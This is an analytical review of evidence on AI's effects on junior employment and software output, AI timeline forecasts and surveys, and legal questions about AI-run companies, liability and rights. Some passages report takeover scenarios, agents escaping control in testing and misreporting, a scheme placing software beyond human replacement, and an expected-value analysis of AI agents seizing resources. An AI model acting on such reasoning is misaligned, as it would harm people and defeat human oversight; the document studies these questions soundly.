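
*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP for between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. It includes only firms that appeared in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, divides them into five groups, and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

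Between 2022 and 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the rest. Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that AI has eliminated 19% of these jobs. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment at these firms rose by 6%.

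The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since. It opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it for help with their own work.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found a similar pattern in government records. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed fifth of industries and states, mainly because hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT appeared. This timing makes the fall harder to attribute to AI, because few firms could have replaced workers with it by then. According to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they were using AI in September 2023, almost a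 year later. However, some firms may have cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, and large employers count for more in job figures than in a count of firms.

### Remote work and education

Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler blame remote work for weak junior hiring. New staff need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, which is harder when everyone works from home. The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame* (2026) reports that they analysed hundreds of millions of hires and job postings, and that the link between AI and weak junior hiring disappeared once they allowed for remote work. Junior hiring of lawyers, who can work remotely but are less exposed to AI, has been weak, while hiring of receptionists, who are highly exposed but work in person, has held up better.

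Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation on their data using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, and the gap shrank only a little. Education made a much larger difference. The table compares employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Factors allowed for | Most exposed fifth compared with least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points lower |
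| Interest rates | 18 points lower |
| Remote work | 15 points lower |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points lower |
| All three | 8 points lower |

The last figure is not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from 19 points lower to 3 points higher, so the data are consistent with a large effect of AI or with none. Controlling for education may remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are good at the written knowledge that degrees teach. But it could equally remove the effect of some other problem in graduate jobs. Employ America points out that recent graduates' unemployment was already worsening relative to other workers' before generative AI was widely used.

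The Harvard economist David Deming also favours remote work as an explanation. He told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. This is weaker evidence against the remote work explanation than it seems, because a lasting cut in hiring takes about four years to have its full effect on a four-year age group. The gap could therefore keep growing after its cause had stopped changing.

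### Graduate unemployment

If AI were shutting graduates out of work, unemployment among them should have risen in summer 2026, when a new class left college and firms were using AI more than ever. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looks for such a rise in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. The paper studies people aged 22 to 25 who have a bachelor's degree and have left education. It compares June to August 2026 with the previous four summers, and compares these graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees.

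Summer unemployment in this group had averaged between 6.3% and 7.8% since 2022, according to TechRadar, and 2026 was not significantly different. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader measure did not show a significant increase in 2026 either. There was some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

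This result and the 19% gap can both be correct. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a warehouse job counts as employed, and total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample fell by only 2%. A household survey can also miss modest changes. If it reached 1,000 recent graduates each summer, a rise in unemployment from 7% to 8.5% would be within the margin of error.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses the same survey and finds that employment in exposed occupations fell among young workers without a degree, while the number of graduates rose. This suggests that graduates may be the wrong group to watch. Unemployment among graduates who had last worked in those occupations also rose by about half a percentage point, so more graduates were finding such jobs and more were losing them. Real hourly pay rose by about 3% for workers aged 30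 to 49 and did not change for those under 30.

### More code, and more waiting for review

Software firms have some of the best records of how AI affects output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are proposed software changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

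Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The increase also reflects changes that affected everyone at the company, whether or not they used AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their colleagues in the same months, they estimated that AI had raised output 1.46-fold. Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools, and the researchers consider their results closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

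Staff do not seem to have inflated the number of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and an AI system reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. For every 11 pull requests that no person reviewed before, there were about 99 afterwards.

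The company did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. So quality did not suddenly collapse, but these measures would miss faults that nobody had noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain in five years.

Review is also limited in public software projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that agents submitted to popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Agents wrote 72% of the comments on the rest. Maintainers may have read some changes without leaving a comment, so the share that went unread is probably below 61%.

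### From code to products people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who used AI with similar ones who didn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But developers with all of these tools started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

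Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people must still do between writing code and publishing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning that extra AI is a very poor replacement for missing human work. If the two count equally in production, 2.8 times as much AI work raises output by 24%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. Faster coding agents would then add almost no further output until the human steps sped up too. The estimate is derived from the same shortfall it explains, so it measures the bottleneck but is not separate proof of its cause.

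App stores received more new apps, but MIT Sloan reports no matching rise in downloads or user reviews. Removing the human bottleneck in production might shift it to customers, who have only so much time for apps. Quartz (2026) cautions that the study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and that some of the new code may reach users months later.

### Adoption and profits

Far more firms use AI now than in 2023. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), reports Census figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes that the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so these figures can't safely be compared directly with the 3.7% from September 2023. A firm also counts as a user whether it has one employee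 asking a chatbot for help with letters or a thousand agents handling orders.

McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. This may be because companies spend their savings on tokens and checking, because competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers, or because profits take longer to appear. Gains could also have grown at companies that already had some, which would not change the share.

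### One-person businesses

Researchers can't tell from the count of new businesses whether AI explains the rise in one-person businesses. Some people credit AI because, if agents can do a team's work, one person should be able to run a business that used to need several employees. But applications to start American businesses had already jumped in 2020, during the pandemic and more than two years before ChatGPT's release. People also start businesses because they cannot find a job, so weak hiring could raise the count even if AI gave founders no help.

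Payroll records are little use here because they omit businesses without employees, and the ADP sample also leaves out any firm founded after January 2021. App store data are more useful, because a single person can make an app. The moderate rise in new apps suggests that AI helps people launch products, while flat usage suggests that many of those products attract few customers. AI therefore probably explains some of the growth in software businesses, but there is much less reason to think it explains new hairdressing and building businesses. A count of one-person firms that earn what a firm with five employees used to earn would be more informative.

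### From doing the work to checking it

At the company He et al. studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost zero to about 90%. Most developers there now tell an AI system what to write and decide whether to accept the result. Managers gained the most, producing about 86% more pull requests after adopting AI, compared with 27% more for ordinary developers. Many managers had written little code before, and assigning work was already their job.

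People assigned to check work do not necessarily check more of it. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after the change, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Much of the added supervision of AI therefore consisted of clicking to approve, which an organisation chart would not show.

Employers seem to want people mainly for work that is hard to specify. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) describes an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. Each manager imagined needing extra capacity for either standardised tasks or tasks that required judgement and knowledge of the context. On a five-point scale, managers given the second kind of task were 0.54 points less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee, and rated human oversight 0.15 points more important. The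 managers were answering about an imaginary vacancy, and a manager with a tight budget might decide differently.

Before the experiment, the same managers said they expected AI to reduce their hiring of both junior and experienced staff over the next two years, with a larger cut for juniors. Rost and Stephany had predicted that demand for experienced staff would rise because firms would want them to oversee AI. If the managers are right, checking AI's work will not create enough jobs to replace those AI removes, at least in these firms.

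### What present data cannot settle

All these records describe AI that leaves some of the work to people. An agent that could also review the code, find the customers and take responsibility for mistakes would leave them none. Data on AI that does only part of the work cannot show how close such an agent is. In Korinek and Suh's model, for example, wages are highest shortly before they collapse, so high wages would not mean that such an agent is far off.

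Early data can also make the outlook seem too bleak. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* compares existing firms with new ones across 84 American industries from 1978 to 1998, when offices were adopting computers. It argues that job losses show up before job creation. Existing firms can cut jobs quickly, while jobs at new firms build up over successive groups of entrants, each of which keeps about 80% of its initial employment. If that pattern holds, a fall in junior hiring now could precede growth in jobs that do not exist yet. But new firms created jobs after 1978 because they needed people, and firms staffed by AI agents that can fully substitute for workers would not need them.

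The economic theories do predict different early signs, and some of these are measurable now.

| Theory | Early sign | Data so far |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh: automation outruns investment | Pay in exposed work rises, then falls while output keeps growing | Pay up about 3% for workers aged 30 to 49, with no fall yet |
| Restrepo: the price of compute caps pay | A profession suddenly loses its high pay when AI masters its main task | The ADP records show firms adjusting hiring, not base pay |
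| Jones and Tonetti: weak links limit output | Large gains on single tasks add little to finished output | 180% more coding activity, 30% more releases |
| Catalini and colleagues: checking stays expensive | Firms release more work that nobody has checked | Pull requests without human review up from 11% to 32% at one company |

The data fit the last two theories best, as would be expected if present AI can only partly substitute for human workers. If that changed, the first signs would probably appear in software. The number of releases would start to grow as fast as the amount of code, and companies would stop reviewing most code changes but would not have to undo more of them later. Employment of experienced programmers, which has held up so far, would then fall along with that of beginners.

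## Forecasts and expert surveys

Employment data lag behind the technology, so anyone preparing for more capable agents has to rely partly on forecasts. Recent forecasts range from 2027 to the end of the century, partly because few forecasters are predicting the same event.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks each respondent for three forecasts, each pairing a year with a probability, such as a 50% chance by 2040. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. The published date depends partly on how the analysts choose to do each step.

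The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel every month. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records of predicting world events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

The AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, writes scenarios and builds models. A scenario follows one path, so it is less likely than any single event in it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the story assigns to its AI. Always choosing the most likely next step can also make a story run too fast. If each of ten steps has a 70% chance of taking one month and a 30% chance of taking four, the story lasts ten months, but the average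 outcome takes 19.

The team's simplest model, in AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecasts an "automated coder", AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it for coding. The model starts from uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

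months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The table shows how much the date moves when one of those numbers changes.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months remaining | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated | 13 | September 2027 |
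| Uplift is only 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |

### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI agents automate coding and then AI research, leading to a misaligned superintelligence by late 2027. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later, and by December they had pushed their forecasts back further. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence.

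The authors grade the scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story. A pace of 75% means that changes which took nine months in the story took 12 months in reality. Their first overall grade was about 65%. A critique on the blog Second Thoughts objected that this grade came mostly from benchmark scores and data centre construction, while the uplift from AI was only 17% of what the authors had predicted. One author replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario.

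In August 2026 they raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them. They thought the scenario had been right about coding automation in early 2026 and nearly right about how far Chinese models lagged. They also listed errors: China had not merged its AI projects, leading laboratories were less secure than the scenario described, and one survey showed no growth in public attention to AI.

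### The November 2026 update

METR's assessment of Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, they said they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

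They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research benefit from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
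| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Their full model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI | February 2027 |

These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The filtered model's 1.7 comes directly from METR's estimate, and Lifland and colleagues call METR's heavily redacted report their biggest single source. The extrapolations from workers' estimates and automation ratings do not depend on that figure, but they rely largely on self-reports from Anthropic and its staff.

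Filtering has its own weakness because it relies on a small share of the simulations. The team simulated many possible futures and kept those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% met this condition. These had unusual settings, and in most of them progress went on to accelerate very quickly. If the real speed-up had a cause that the model leaves out, progress might not continue that way. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

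When a result was so unlikely under a model, either the model or the result may be wrong. Raising the probability of a 1.7-fold speed-up from 4% to 50% requires evidence that is 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it is not. METR's report may be that strong, but METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

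Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam extends his criticism of METR's chart to these forecasts. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on research tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These times are less than a hundredth of what the original AI 2027 scenario implied.

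A hundredfold gap would close in a little over two years if the length of the tasks AI can do doubled every four months. Naam's argument therefore depends more on his finding that the gap widened between June and October than on its size. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the typical internal tasks AI can do are only two or three times shorter than METR's tests suggest, and that the difference is not growing rapidly. Redwood's estimate is for a 50% success rate and Naam's is for 80%, which may explain part of the disagreement.

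### Two large expert surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

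That condition is easy to miss. A forecaster who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of agreement at 40% by 2050, and at 50% only by the late 2050s. The question is also about when panellists will agree, and some may take years to accept that a system qualifies. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the institute for asking experts what other panellists will say. A reader replied that researchers often use such indirect questions to get more honest answers.

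AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses. About 10% of those invited replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098.

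### Why the dates differ

| Forecast | Milestone | Answers from | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Panel agrees that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Every task | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | Every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |

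How a question is worded can change a forecast by decades. Respondents to AI Impacts' survey expected occupations to be automated 56 years after tasks, even though machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could do nearly every job. The researchers do not know why the gap is so large.

The date of a survey matters less, but still a great deal. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the forecast year for a 50% chance that AI could do every task was 2059. It moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. If it had kept moving five years earlier each year, it would now be about 2032. Both large surveys collected their answers before METR's assessment and the mathematical results of autumn 2026, and no major panel appears to have published answers collected since then.

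Definitions explain much of the gap between forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher and forecasts for AGI, because AI could automate research at one company long before it could do everyone else's office work. They explain less of the gap between forecasts for AI that can do white-collar work. Lifland and colleagues define that milestone as AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task, a higher standard of skill than the institute's 90th percentile. Yet they give it a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, while the institute's experts give AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, once the chance that it never arrives this century is included. Some of this difference comes from the rules on cost, commercial release and agreement, and from the assumption that nobody slows development. But the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

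A looser definition produces much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a survey of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews conducted in early October 2026. The survey defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% of respondents thought it already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. But 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some respondents expected that breakthrough soon.

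### What respondents expect for society

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to compare AI's effect by 2040 with earlier technologies. Experts gave a 35% chance that it would resemble electricity, 24% that it would resemble agriculture and 11% that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. Among experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. About two-thirds of both experts and the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

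Forecasts of economic growth are more modest. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Klement describes a study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Even in the rapid scenario, only the AI industry specialists expected the economy to grow by more than 4% a year. These forecasts fit the idea that tasks people still do would hold back output, though they cover only a few years.

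Apart from the 2098 date for automating every occupation, there are few forecasts about employment. An expert panel organised by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in late 2025 rated inequality and unemployment among the five risks that would still have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even after cost-effective precautions. But according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a catastrophe could mean $100 billion in losses, which is much less severe than mass unemployment. Tao Lin, an Anthropic researcher who expects broadly superhuman AI around the end of 2027, told an interviewer that people could eventually become permanently unemployable, according to Free Press Journal. He added that automating physical work would first require billions of robots.

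AI capable of doing a job may take years to replace the people in it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge work jobs by 2034. He gives even odds that it would take at least another ten years before AI was actually doing half of them.

AI Impacts' respondents gave a median chance of 10%, and a mean of 18%, that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median had been 5% a year earlier. IDM reports that an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament produced an estimate near 3% for extinction from AI this century, but that question did not include disempowerment. Neither figure can be compared directly with Christiano's odds of a takeover, which depend on how carefully companies develop AI. AI Impacts' low response rate adds to the uncertainty, since worried researchers may have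 been more or less willing to reply than others.

Many Americans are worried too. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity and 63% that it would escape human control. "Somewhat likely" might mean 20% to one person and 60% to another, so the survey is a better measure of how widespread the worry is than of how probable people think extinction is. Among people who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

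Many researchers want slower development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of respondents to a survey, apparently the Cybernews one, favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. Nearly half of the Cybernews respondents also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, which is consistent with wanting more time to make it safe.

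### Track records

Forecasters have most often been too slow about what AI can do. In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and specialists gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider range of forecasts and found similar errors:

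| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | 2026 |
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI 2027: leading company's annual revenue rate in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

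The institute's panel made a similar error in spring 2026. Experts expected the longest METR time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd says many of his own estimates were low because he doubted that the faster progress since 2024 would last.

Other forecasts expected progress too soon. Suleyman's two-year deadline for an AI entrepreneur passed unmet, and early gradings of AI 2027 found much less uplift than it had predicted. Todd judges that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since changes they promised in six months took between six and 18 months. Anthropic forecast powerful AI by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considered unlikely. In late November 2026, close to that date, people still directed Anthropic's research.

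Forecasters have been more accurate about the economy. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none. However, he chose which forecasts to assess, and most of the ones that he says underestimated the pace of change were about test scores or revenue.

Accurate predictions of test scores do not establish when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about AGI, because one of them thinks the tests are a poor measure of the ability to do real work. Someone who correctly predicted that AI would master FrontierMath has shown some understanding of how fast AI learns mathematics, but any forecast they make of when an agent could run a company is still untested.

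## Laws and company commitments

An agent able to run a company would still need a legal way to own property and sign contracts. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks American company law already provides one, though most lawyers would probably say that none exists.

### The company without owners

A limited liability company (LLC) is a common American business form. Its owners are called members, and a contract called the operating agreement sets out how it makes decisions. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes how a person could put software in charge of one:

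1. She founds an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She gives it an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. She transfers the software and the machines it runs on to the company.
4. She resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

If AI software runs a company and no human inside the company can overrule it, the company is a legal person even though the software is not. The company can therefore own property, sign contracts and sue.

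It is doubtful whether an LLC can continue after its only member leaves. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on the same model act, as Bayern notes on Oxford Law Blogs (2019). By default, that act dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this default. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replies that courts would not let the company continue, because that would defeat the purpose of the law.

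Bayern's second version avoids this objection. The founder sets up two companies, makes each a member of the other, and then resigns from both. Alternatively, human members could remain under an agreement that requires so many approvals that in practice they could never overrule the software. Within the United States, one permissive state would be enough, because the law of a company's home state governs its internal affairs. Other countries might be less permissive, and Burri (2016) expects legal challenges wherever someone tries it.

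Bayern's reading of the statutes is plausible, but no court appears to have ruled on it, and a legislature could block the technique by requiring a human member. The company would have to obey ordinary regulation, and it would lose any lawsuit it failed to answer. People who want an AI-run business don't need the technique, since they can own the company and follow the software's advice. The technique matters mainly because it would leave nobody with authority to replace the software.

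### States that deny AI legal personhood

Legal personhood is the ability to hold legal rights and duties. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that lawmakers in twelve American states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI legal personhood, declare AI incapable of consciousness, or include related provisions. Four of these bills have passed.

| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
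| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals and objects | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies personhood to AI | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Stops courts and agencies from recognising AI as a person | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Belongs to the same group of bills | Passed |
| Oklahoma | Denies personhood to AI | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026, but not among the four that became law |
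| Ohio | Also bars AI from leading a business or owning property | Introduced in 2025, not passed |
| Missouri | Also bars AI from corporate roles and property | Pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Denies personhood and stops people using AI as a shield from criminal liability | Proposed in September 2026 |

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June. Trau's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported that Ohio was unlikely to pass any AI rules before its December deadline.

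A law that only denies personhood to AI would probably not stop Bayern's technique, because the legal person in his scheme is the company. Ohio's bill goes further and would keep AI out of leadership positions in any business, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). The bill would stop a firm like Skyfall from appointing an AI chief executive in Ohio, but perhaps not from appointing a person who approved everything the AI recommended.

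### Who answers for an agent's actions

Supporters of these bans want to stop companies from blaming their software. In *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (Public Radio Tulsa, 2026), Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, says that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He worries that the maker of a self-driving car could blame the car for a crash. Courts can already reject that defence. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

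Contract law is fairly easy to apply when AI agents do roughly what their users expect. Nearly every American state has adopted a law under which software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. Applying the law gets harder as instructions become more general. Hadfield and Koh point out that employers are usually bound only by what their agents had actual or apparent authority to do, and that the law rarely makes people pay for harm they could not foresee. A user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million has neither clearly authorised nor ruled out a ten-year lease on a warehouse.

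Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to assign liability for harm caused by AI agents. The first is to register every agent to a person or company that is accountable for everything the agent does. This gives victims someone to sue, but it would require new liability rules, and users may have no reliable way to control their agents. The second is to let agents be sued in their own names and require them to hold assets that a court can seize. If an agent had $50,000 and caused $1 million of damage, its victims would recover at most 5%. Compulsory insurance could cover the rest, but insurers would have to set premiums even though nobody has measured how often agents cause harm.

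*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) supports limited personhood for AI because some harms cannot be satisfactorily attributed to a developer, operator or user. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* replies that the law can already divide responsibility among several parties. A California case may test how far existing law reaches. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents. According to Way Into AI, the attorney general says the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing but publicly reported only 27 cases. But OpenAI both built and ran those agents, so the case may not settle who is liable when a customer runs one.

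Registration would also make it possible to keep records of agents' behaviour. Companies have to register before they can use the courts, but agents have no comparable system. Hadfield and Koh suggest that records could deter cheating, provided agents could not erase or falsify them. They also suggest licences for agents that work in fields such as law and finance. Both ideas are harder to apply because agents can be copied. If a regulator blacklists one copy, its owner can start another from the same weights under a new name, so a register would have to identify the model and the owner as well as the individual agent.

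### Rights as a way to keep the peace

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), argue that giving AI systems some legal rights would protect people. In their view, when the aims of AI systems and humans conflict, each side has reason to attack first, even though both would do better in peace. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The AI systems would then profit from trade and lose those profits if they attacked.

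Suppose a group of agents has a 50% chance of seizing resources worth 100 units and will lose everything if it fails. The attempt is worth 50 units on average. If the agents can't own anything, peace is worth nothing to them, but if they could earn four units a year from trade for 20 years, peace would be worth 80. If their chance of success rose to 90%, attacking would be worth 90 and would again be the better choice. Rights to own property and trade therefore protect people less when the agents are more likely to win.

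People would also need something worth buying, and Restrepo's model suggests that what they could sell would become a very small part of the economy. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* adds that personhood could let AI systems accumulate resources and power legally. Salib and Goldstein's argument is most convincing for a period when agents are capable enough to trade but still depend on people.

### The companies' own thresholds

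Rules about ownership do little to slow AI research, because the companies doing it already have human owners. The rules that apply most directly to AI-led research are ones the companies wrote for themselves.

Anthropic says it has crossed its threshold of AI doubling the pace of progress, but its safety policy does not require it to stop. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

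The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels. AI reaches "High" when it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then meet a security standard. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating. AI reaches "Critical" when it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or when it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

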